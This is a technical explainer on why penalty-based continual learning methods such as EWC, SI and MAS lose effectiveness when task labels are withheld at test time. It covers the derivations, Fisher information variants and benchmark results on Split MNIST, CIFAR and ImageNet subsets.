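# Why penalty-based continual learning fails on realistic task sequences: cross-task discrimination and recalibration on past tasks

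## Background: learning tasks one after another

Continual learning is the area of machine learning in which training data arrives in stages and changes over time. The models are usually neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that increases with the network's errors on the training examples. In ordinary training, all the examples are available from the start and are presented in shuffled order. In continual learning, the examples come in blocks called tasks, and most or all of the old examples are unavailable by the time a new task begins.

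After training on a second task, a neural network often fails at the first, even if it performed well on it before. This sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is expensive. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that companies with new data tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, because a quick update on the new data alone does not work. Penalty methods, which try to prevent forgetting by keeping important weights near their old values, are among the best-known remedies. They work well in some tests and barely at all in others, and much of the difference depends on whether the model is told which task an input belongs to.

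### Why networks forget

Early researchers expected new learning to interfere somewhat with old learning. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the interference would be mild, since the many small weight changes might mostly cancel out. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that it could be severe, in an experiment that French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials, its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

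A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reported the same rapid loss of well-learned items. He also found that his models did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, and sometimes got worse. This second problem is one of discrimination rather than retention, and the two are still easy to confuse.

French traces the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that makes networks useful. Many weights contribute to many answers, rather than each sum having its own weights. This lets the network generalise to inputs it has never seen, but it also means that a change made for one answer disturbs others. Every possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point in space. Training on the first task moves the network to a point where the loss on that task is low. Training on the second moves it somewhere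 else, and the second task's loss does not measure how this move affects the first task. In places, the first task's loss also rises so sharply that a small change in the weights is enough to destroy earlier learning.

Lack of room is not the explanation. If the same network trains on a mixture of examples from both tasks, it learns both, so a good setting of the weights exists and sequential training simply misses it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing methods, put the difficulty in a formula. The goal is to find weights $\theta$ that minimise the total expected loss over all $T$ tasks,

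$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y)\right],$$

where $D_t$ is the data distribution of task $t$, $f_\theta(x)$ the network's output for input $x$, and $y$ the correct answer. During training on the latest task, only the last term of the sum is easy to estimate. The others need data that is no longer there.

### Classes, scores and heads

Image classification is still the main test bed for continual learning, according to *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026). A class is a category, such as "cat", and a task is typically a small group of classes that the network learns at the same time. In an example from the supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), the first task contains pictures of cats and chickens, and the second contains pictures of dogs and ducks.

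A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is all the layers except the last, turns a picture into a list of numbers that describe it. The head, or output layer, turns that description into one score (or logit) for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class $o$ is $e^{z_o} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_o$ is its score and the sum runs over all the classes being considered.

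A model's prediction depends heavily on which classes it compares. Suppose a photograph of a cat gets a score of 3 for cat, 1 for chicken, 4 for dog and 0.5 for duck. A multi-head model has a separate output layer for each task. If the user specifies that the picture comes from the first task, which covers cats and chickens, the model compares only those two scores and predicts "cat" with a probability of 88%. A single-head model has one output layer for all four classes, so with the same scores it predicts "dog" with a probability of 69% and gives "cat" only 25%.

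Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, describe the extreme case in which a task has only one class, so naming the task gives away the answer. The choice of head also affects what an experiment can show. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) observes that with separate heads, any drop in performance on an old task must come from changes deeper in the network. With a shared head, the drop can also come from new classes competing with old ones at the output.

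### Three settings

A task label identifies which task an example belongs to. It can be available during training, at test time, at both or at neither. During training, the label shows where one task stops and the next begins, which many methods require because they do some bookkeeping at each boundary. At test time, it narrows the list of possible answers. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias define their three settings by the test-time label alone, and their main experiments provided the label during training in all three.

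| Setting | Task label at test time | Question about a new picture | Mapping to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given | Cat or chicken? (or, for the second task: dog or duck?) | input and task → class within the task |
| Domain-incremental | Not given, not needed | Mammal or bird? | input → shared answer |
| Class-incremental | Not given, must in effect be worked out | Cat, chicken, dog or duck? | input → task and class within it |

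In task-incremental learning, training a separate network for each task avoids forgetting, because the task label identifies which network to use. The interesting problem is to do better by letting tasks share what they have in common. In domain-incremental learning, separate networks don't work without some way of recognising the task. But the possible answers stay the same across tasks, so a model that mistakes a dog for a cat can still correctly classify it as a mammal.

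Class-incremental learning is the most demanding setting. The model has to distinguish cats from chickens and dogs from ducks, but also cats from dogs, even though it never trained on the two together. Most systems assign a picture directly to one of the four classes, which implicitly identifies the task, rather than identifying the task in a separate step.

Task-incremental tests usually use multi-head models, and tests in the other two settings usually use single-head models. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) notes that the head is part of the network's design, while the setting describes the conditions of the test. A network with one shared head can still use a task label, for instance in its hidden layers.

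### Three families of remedy

Penalty methods add a term to the training loss that grows as weights move away from their old values, and it grows faster for weights estimated to be more important to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the standard example, multiplies each weight's squared change by that weight's estimated importance.

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training data for the new one. These examples come either from a small store of saved data or from a second model that generates imitations. Replay is the most popular family of methods, but it requires storage and repeated computation.

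Dynamic architectures add or reserve separate parts of the network for each task, so that training on a new task does not change the parts used for earlier ones. These methods must then select the right part for each input, and the simplest designs use the task label to do so.

### Measuring forgetting

The usual bookkeeping starts with a grid of accuracies. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the share of test examples from task $j$ that the model classifies correctly after it has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. Average accuracy after task $k$ is

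$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}.$$

On its own this figure hides a lot. A model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that learned the first perfectly and then refused to budge. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add a forgetting measure, the best accuracy the model ever had on a task minus its accuracy now:

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}.$$

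Overall forgetting is the mean over all earlier tasks. In Chaudhry and colleagues' worked example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the model learns four tasks in turn, so forgetting on that task is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced an older measure, backward transfer, which compares the final accuracy with the accuracy just after the task was learned. For the same run it gives 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which does not count the loss of the brief improvement to 0.8. Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the gap between the model's accuracy on its newest task and that of a model trained on all the data so far. A heavy penalty can keep forgetting low but make intransigence high.

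These measures show that accuracy fell, but not why. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) argues that accuracy cannot distinguish a class that now scores just below another from one the network has completely forgotten. Psychologists ran into a version of this problem decades ago, when they found that some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn it very quickly, while others could not.

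A shared head adds another ambiguity, because the forgetting measure can go up even when the old scores are intact. Suppose the photograph above has the same cat and chicken scores as it did after the first task. The model answered "cat" before the second task, but now it answers "dog" because the new dog score is higher.

Researchers judge a result by comparing it with two reference points. The lower one is sequential fine-tuning, which trains on the tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting, and the upper one is joint training, which uses the data of all tasks at once. van de Ven and colleagues measured both on two standard benchmarks. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each.

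| Final average accuracy (%) | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, sequential fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Split MNIST, joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Split CIFAR-100, sequential fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Split CIFAR-100, joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The 19.9% is about what a model would score if it classified the last pair of digits almost perfectly and everything else wrongly, since that pair is one of five tasks. The lower bound looks higher in the other two settings partly because guessing between two options is right half the time. The upper bound, joint training, also drops on Split CIFAR-100, from 78.8% to 49.8%, when the task label is removed. Some of the difficulty of class-incremental learning is therefore unrelated to the order of the data, because picking one class from a hundred is harder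 than picking one from ten.

For the task-incremental setting, van de Ven and colleagues consider sequential fine-tuning too weak a baseline. They prefer to compare against a set of small separate networks, one per task, that together have as many weights as the single shared network. This baseline reaches 99.6% accuracy on Split MNIST, so a continual learning method can improve on it by at most 0.4 percentage points.

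### What makes a sequence realistic

A deployed system seldom gets a task label with each input. Chaudhry and colleagues consider single-head testing, where the model gets no task label, more practical because the label is extra supervision that somebody has to supply. The first feature of a realistic task sequence is therefore that task labels are missing at test time.

Natural data has no built-in division into tasks, as Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) stress in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*. Researchers choose the boundaries, and their choice influences the result. When Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, split one record of network traffic into 9-day, 30-day and 44-day tasks, the measured forgetting depended on the split.

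Classes also recur in practice. Someone who photographs cats this month will probably photograph them next month too, yet the standard benchmarks show each class during only one task. Some newer tests relax this restriction. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) uses the Si-Blurry scenario, which confines some classes to a single task and scatters some examples of the other classes at random across tasks, so that classes recur and the boundaries between tasks blur.

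The last defining feature is a limit on keeping old data, for privacy, storage or computational reasons. Without this limit, joint training would solve the problem. Published comparisons often apply it loosely. Li and colleagues found that methods account for memory inconsistently, with some storing raw images and others abstract features. They also list two ways in which standard tests can be easier than realistic settings. Models may train on each task's data many times, whereas a real stream might provide it only once, and tasks tend to group related classes, which gives the model contextual clues.

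Most of the evidence on penalty methods comes from sequences that are realistic in only some of these respects. In class-incremental Split MNIST, the model gets no task label at test time and has restricted access to old data, but the task boundaries are clean and no digit ever returns. Adding the missing features does not always make the test harder. In a supplement, van de Ven and colleagues built a version of Split MNIST with gradual transitions in which the first pair of digits reappears at the end. Sequential fine-tuning scored 43.1% on it in the class-incremental setting, against 19.9% on the standard version, probably because the last part of training contained two pairs of digits instead of one.

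## How penalty methods protect old weights, and where the protection weakens

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu et al., 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While a network learns task B, EWC adds a term to the training loss to stand in for the loss on task A, which is no longer available. It computes this term from two numbers that it saves for each weight when task A ends. Several later methods keep the same form and change only how they measure each weight's importance.

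### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Bayes' rule turns a prior, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights $\theta$ is before the data arrives, into a posterior, which describes how plausible it is afterwards. With data $D_A$ and $D_B$ from two tasks, the rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

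The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, which is easy to compute during training. The second is the posterior after task A, which serves as the prior for task B. It contains all the information about the weights from task A's data. If the network could retain this posterior exactly, learning the tasks one after the other would lose nothing compared with learning them together.

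Nobody can write down that posterior for a network with millions of weights, so EWC approximates it around the old solution $\theta_A^*$, the weights at the end of task A. The posterior peaks there, so its slope is zero, and the curvature determines how fast the probability drops in each direction:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_A^*) + \text{constant}.$$

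The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. The Laplace approximation replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the old solution.

A network with a million weights would need a table with a trillion entries. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. As *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) notes, this cuts storage for $p$ weights from the order of $p^2$ numbers to the order of $p$. EWC also replaces the second derivatives with the Fisher information, which requires only first derivatives:

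$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_A^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta_A^*}.$$

In words, $F_i$ measures how strongly a small change to weight $i$ would alter the log-probability of an answer. It squares that effect and averages it over old inputs and over the answers the trained network would give to them. This number is the weight's importance. The loss for task B becomes

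$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i}^*)^2.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. The method stores three numbers per weight (the current value, the old value and the importance) and no old examples. It needs a signal when a task ends, because it measures importance then.

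### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, and task A leaves both of them at 1. The first has an importance of 10 and the second has an importance of 0.1. Task B has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}[(\theta_1 - 3)^2 + (\theta_2 - 3)^2]$, so on its own it would move both weights to 3. With $\lambda = 1$, each weight settles where the pull of the new task balances the pull of its spring:

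$$(\theta - 3) + F(\theta - 1) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{3 + F}{1 + F}.$$

The important first weight barely moves, stopping at 1.18, while the unimportant second weight goes almost all the way, stopping at 2.82.

A uniform penalty with the same total stiffness does worse on both tasks. The task A column below assumes that task A's loss has the same shape as the penalty.

| Penalty | Final weights | Loss on task A | Loss on task B |
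|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 3 | 20.20 | 0 |
| Uniform, importance 5.05 each | 1.33 and 1.33 | 0.55 | 2.79 |
| EWC, importances 10 and 0.1 | 1.18 and 2.82 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

EWC improves on the uniform penalty only if some weights matter more to task A than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reasoned that many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well on task A, so one that also suits task B probably lies near the weights already learned.

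### What the first experiments showed

The first test of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) used permuted MNIST, in which each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed, random way and the network has to recognise the digits in the scrambled images. With no penalty, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. A penalty applied equally to every weight preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task and retained the first, and its error rate grew only modestly over a longer series of tasks.

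Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original paper under the same title and found the same pattern on permuted MNIST and on a version with rotated digits. EWC greatly reduced forgetting but made new tasks slightly harder to learn. In both benchmarks, every task has the same ten digits as possible answers, so neither requires the network to compare classes from different tasks.

The second original test was harder. An agent learned ten Atari video games in random order, sometimes returning to an earlier one. Each game was worth up to 1 point, awarded for human-level play, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC the total never reached 1, because the agent forgot each game as it learned the next. With EWC the agent learned to play several games, helped by a module that recognised the current game, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a few weights reserved for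 each game. The agent still scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

### Other ways to decide what to protect

EWC measures importance once, after training on a task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, keep a running account instead. At each training step, weight $k$ changes by a small amount $\delta_k$. Multiplying this by the gradient $g_k$, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, gives the weight's share of the change in the loss. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) adds up $-g_k\delta_k$ over the whole task to get $\omega_k$, the total drop in loss credited to the weight. With plain gradient descent, $\delta_k$ is proportional to $g_k$, so each weight only has to add up its squared updates, as *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out. SI then divides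 the credit by the square of the distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight travelled:

$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}.$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. The penalty is $c\,\Omega_k(\theta_k - \theta_k^*)^2$, where $c$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

In the two-weight example, suppose the first weight started task A at 3 and moved to 1. Its part of task A's loss, $5(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, fell by 20. Dividing by the squared distance gives $\Omega_1 = 20/2^2 = 5$. With $c = 1$, the penalty is $5(\theta_1 - 1)^2$, the same as EWC's. In real training, networks learn from small random batches of data, and the resulting noise inflates the credit each weight gets for reducing the loss, so Zenke and colleagues usually had to set $c$ below 1.

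Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, raise another problem with SI. Most practical vision systems start from a network that has already trained on a large dataset. A weight in such a network can be essential to a new task without moving much, and SI then underestimates it. Their own method, Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), measures how sensitive the outputs are to each weight:

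$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f_\theta(x_n)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

The formula doesn't use labels, so MAS can measure importance on unlabelled data, including the inputs the model receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera with a fixed view. Its model doesn't need to retain how things look under other conditions, which frees weights for new tasks.

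These methods are more alike than their derivations suggest. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information. He attributes both SI's similarity to this square root and its good performance to a bias in how SI estimates importance. Taking a square root would shrink the ratios between the weights' importances. For example, the ratio between importances of 10 and 0.1 would fall from 100 to 10.

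Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, leave out importances altogether and constrain what the network outputs. Before training on task B, they run all of task B's images through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes. If dogs and ducks follow cats and chickens, the old network might call a photograph of a dog 90% cat and 10% chicken. Both answers are wrong, but together they record how the old network behaves. Li and Hoiem then add an output layer for the new classes, train it alone for a while, and finally train the whole network on the loss

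$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o\sum_i y_i'\log\hat{y}_i', \qquad y_i' = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}},$$

where $y_i$ is the recorded probability of old class $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the current one, adjusted in the same way. Setting $T = 2$ gives small probabilities more influence, so 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The weights can move freely as long as these outputs stay roughly the same.

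Li and Hoiem's method makes no assumption about the shape of the old loss, but it protects the old behaviour only on the new images. Photographs of dogs and ducks may reveal little about how the network handles cats and chickens. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images can be a poor sample of the old task, although the method worked well in their experiments.

### Errors in the approximation

The EWC penalty matches the old loss only near the old solution. In the two-weight example, the second weight moves from 1 to 2.82 because task A's loss curved gently at 1. If that loss rose steeply beyond 2, the penalty would not reflect it. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, adds that each weight's effect on the outputs changes as the other weights move, while the stored importances stay fixed. The importances are also averages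 over all old inputs, so a weight that is vital to a few of those inputs can get a low importance.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found evidence of such errors in their own method. They trained an agent on one Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the importance estimates were informative. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much damage as noise that mostly spared the important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights do not matter, and called its reliance on a single point a significant weakness.

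Keeping only the diagonal causes a different error, because it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose task A depends only on the sum of two weights, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$ and both weights at 1. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Raising both by 1 increases the loss by 2. The diagonal penalty is 1 in both cases, so it discourages a harmless change that might help task B and underestimates the damage from a harmful one.

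### What happens as tasks pile up

The derivation above covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions for both earlier tasks, using either two penalties or one that combines them. Huszár (2017) showed in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that separate penalties count task A twice. The network learned task B under task A's penalty, so a penalty centered on the task B solution already includes some of task A's influence.

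In the two-weight example, task B's loss has a curvature of 1, so its importance for each weight is 1. The combined loss of the two tasks is lowest at 1.18 for the first weight and 2.82 for the second. The separate springs balance at 1.02 and 2.65 instead, so both weights end up too close to the value that suits task A. Huszár's correction uses a single spring per weight, anchored at the latest solution, and adds the importances, which gives stiffnesses of 11 and 1.1. The result is exact for losses with this simple shape, and storage stays constant however many tasks arrive. Huszár notes that tuning a separate $\lambda$ for each task could partly hide the bias. The title of the EWC team's 2018 reply called the penalty "empirically valid".

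Even with the correction, adding up importances makes the network more rigid. Suppose each task adds 1 to the importance of a weight, and each new task's loss has a curvature of 1 in that weight. Training on the tenth task then moves the weight only a tenth of the way to the value that minimizes that task's loss, and training on the hundredth moves it only a hundredth of the way. Chaudhry and colleagues call this rigidity intransigence and measure it alongside forgetting. Online EWC multiplies the accumulated importance by a decay factor at each task, which leaves more freedom for new learning, but the oldest tasks lose their protection.

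Most experiments are too short to show the long-term effects of this rigidity. Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023), in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, built a generator that produces an unlimited supply of new two-dimensional shapes. They trained networks on 500 tasks of ten shapes each, in the class-incremental setting. The performance of EWC, SI and Learning without Forgetting deteriorated rapidly after only ten tasks. Even with 20,000 stored images, replay began to lose accuracy after a few dozen tasks. The test cannot show whether rigidity caused the penalty methods to deteriorate, because the networks also had to work without task labels, which is difficult for these methods even on short sequences.

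The main control over rigidity is $\lambda$, and its best value is hard to predict. In the two-weight example, $\lambda = 100$ holds even the unimportant weight at 1.18, so the network learns very little of task B. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the important weight moves to 2.82 and the network loses task A. When Wiest tuned EWC for five kinds of problem, the best values ranged from 0.11 for labelling the regions of an image to 900,000 for a model that generates handwritten digits. Researchers usually find a good value by running the whole task sequence several times and comparing the final scores. A deployed system goes through its tasks only once, so it cannot go back and choose a better $\lambda$.

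### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

Part of the confusion about $\lambda$ comes from differences in how the importances are computed. Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no code and did not explain in detail how they computed the Fisher information, so other researchers computed it in different ways. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) identifies five versions in use and compares them.

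The Fisher information averages the squared gradient over every answer the network might give, weighted by that answer's probability. The exact version does this for every old training image and needs a separate gradient for each class. To reduce computation, one version uses only 500 random images, and another uses all the images but samples a single class for each from the network's own predictions. The "empirical Fisher" uses only the correct class. The crudest version also uses the correct class, but squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each image's gradient. If a weight's gradient is 2 for one image and -2 for another, the average of the squares is 4, but the two gradients cancel in the batch, so the squared batch gradient is 0.

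Batching is a natural shortcut in PyTorch, the standard software for training networks, because PyTorch's batch operations return only the combined gradient. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, batch the computation, so van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in published work. Dziadzio and colleagues used Avalanche for their EWC results.

The comparison used a multi-head model in the task-incremental setting on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks. Each version had its own best $\lambda$.

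| Version | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.6 | 668 |
| One sampled class per image | 83.8 | 817 |
| Correct class only | 83.3 | 817 |
| Correct class only, in batches | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

The exact versions scored about 1 to 1.5 percentage points higher, with standard errors of around 0.7 points on each figure. On the easier Split MNIST, all five versions scored about 99%. The versions differed more in the $\lambda$ they needed, which on Split MNIST was orders of magnitude higher for the batched version than for the exact one. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from a paper that used a different version could therefore end up with almost no protection, or with a network that can hardly learn. For researchers short on time, van de Ven recommends computing the exact version on fewer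 images.

### Importance that vanishes

A network can also become too good at a task for EWC to protect it. The empirical Fisher depends on the gradient of the loss, and when the network gives the correct answer with near certainty, that gradient is close to zero. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, work this out for the output layer. The importance of the weights $w_k$ that produce the score for class $k$ is

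$$\Omega_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_k - y_k)^2\,h^2\right],$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $h$ is the layer's input. If the network gives a cat photograph an 88% probability of being a cat, the first factor is about 0.014 for the cat weights. At 99.9% it is 0.000001. Training continues until the network is confident, and EWC measures importance right afterwards, when there is least to measure.

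Others had run into this problem before. Aljundi and colleagues based MAS on the network's outputs partly because the gradient of the loss is near zero after training. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) describes an EWC penalty that was about a ten-thousandth the size of the ordinary loss when the importances came from a fully trained model. The workaround was to measure the importances at the tenth epoch, before training had finished.

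The exact Fisher information also shrinks, but more slowly, because it includes the wrong answers, weighted by the probability the network assigns them. When the network's confidence $p$ is 99.9%, the exact factor is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001, a thousand times the empirical factor.

Liu and Chang's fix, EWC-DR ("done right"), reverses the sign of every score while measuring importance. For the cat photograph with scores of 3 for cat and 1 for chicken, the reversed scores are −3 and −1, and the probability of cat drops from 88% to 12%. The loss now has a large gradient, so weights that strongly supported the correct answer receive high importance. The factor for the cat weights rises from 0.014 to 0.78. The reversal affects only the measurement, so the network's predictions and its training on the current task do not change.

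Liu and Chang also criticise MAS, for the opposite fault. It gives high importance to weights that affect any score far from zero, including large negative scores for classes the network has already ruled out. Protecting the weights behind these negative scores does little for the old task and makes the new one harder to learn.

They tested the methods in the class-incremental setting, without stored examples. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, starting from random weights and making at least 180 passes through each task's data. Some sequences divided the classes equally among the tasks. Others had a "big start", in which the first task contained about half of the classes. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-Subset each have 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. The figures are averages over three runs.

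| Final accuracy (%) | EWC | Online EWC | SI | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 equal tasks | 10.6 | 17.5 | 9.9 | 23.4 | 29.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 equal tasks | 5.5 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | 14.6 | 29.7 | 19.3 | 35.4 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 10 equal tasks | 10.6 | 12.8 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-Subset, 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 13.7 | 58.9 |
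| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 equal tasks | 11.4 | 16.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 | 21.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 100 classes, then 10 tasks of 10 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 15.3 | 31.4 |

With ten equal tasks, a network that knew the latest task perfectly and nothing else would score 10%, and with twenty it would score 5%. Plain EWC scores very close to those figures. EWC-DR scores well above them, but its accuracy still falls steeply as the number of tasks grows. The big-start results make any method that keeps the network rigid look better than it is, since a network that learned the first 50 of 100 classes perfectly and nothing afterwards would score 50%. Liu and Chang describe EWC-DR as a competitive baseline and do not present it as the state of the art.

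They also trained a model that combines images and text on four question-answering and reasoning tasks. Accuracy on the second task fell from 72.9% to 52.1% by the end of the sequence with EWC, and from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR. Both methods reached about 59% on the final task, so in this case the extra protection did not noticeably reduce the model's ability to learn a new task.

Some of EWC-DR's improvement over EWC may come from an EWC baseline whose penalty was too weak. If confidence shrank every importance value by the same factor, a larger $\lambda$ would cancel the effect exactly. The supplement reports results across a range of $\lambda$ values for EWC-DR but not for plain EWC. The experiments also use PyCIL, whose standard version of EWC computes importance in batches and so needs an especially large $\lambda$.

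Wiest's experiments separate the two effects. He argues that the underlying problem is uneven weighting, because old examples that the network fits badly dominate the importances, while those it fits well contribute almost nothing. His variant, improved EWC, divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the error at the output, plus a small constant, so that most examples count about equally. He then rescaled the importances of both methods to the same average and chose $\lambda$ for each on separate validation images. On ten tasks from ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of objects, EWC reached 64.2% and improved EWC 66.2%, compared with 28.1% for sequential fine-tuning. This 2-point gain is far smaller than those in the table above, but the conditions were different. Wiest started from a pre-trained network and trained for only two passes per task, which probably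 left it less confident. The best $\lambda$ for both methods was also the largest he tried, so a wider search might have changed the gap.

EWC-DR had mixed results in a broader comparison by Wiest, where each method's settings were chosen using the same scores that were reported. On ImageNet-R, it scored 56.9%, below plain EWC's 59.8%. On labelling image regions, it scored 30.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct regions, compared with 9.5 for EWC and 46.8 for improved EWC.

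Uneven weighting is especially harmful when some training labels are wrong, because the network fits those examples badly and they produce large gradients. In a small network that Wiest trained with 5% of the labels flipped, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under EWC and 5% under improved EWC. He also flipped a quarter of the training labels in CIFAR-100 and, at test time, told the network which task each image came from. Accuracy fell from 56.2% to 27.7% with EWC, from 59.3% to 46.0% with EWC-DR, and from 59.8% to 53.2% with improved EWC.

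## What happens when the task label is withheld at test time

By 2019, published results for EWC contradicted each other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues and Zenke and colleagues had found that it protected old tasks well, while other groups reported that it failed badly. Van de Ven and Tolias pointed out that some tests gave the model a task label with each test image and others did not. They ran the same methods on the same data in all three settings. With the label, EWC and SI came close to joint training. When the label was withheld and the answer depended on the task, they did little or no better than an unprotected network.

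### The same methods in three settings

Van de Ven and Tolias used Split MNIST and a ten-task version of permuted MNIST. In the task- and domain-incremental versions of permuted MNIST, the model has to identify only the digit. It is told which pixel permutation was applied in the task-incremental version, but not in the domain-incremental version. In the class-incremental version, it has to identify both the digit and the permutation, which makes 100 possible answers.

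All the methods trained the same kind of network, and van de Ven and Tolias searched a range of penalty strengths for EWC and SI. The table also includes generative replay, which uses imitations of old images. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Final accuracy (%) | Split MNIST: task | Split MNIST: domain | Split MNIST: class | Permuted MNIST: task | Permuted MNIST: domain | Permuted MNIST: class |
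|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 33.9 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
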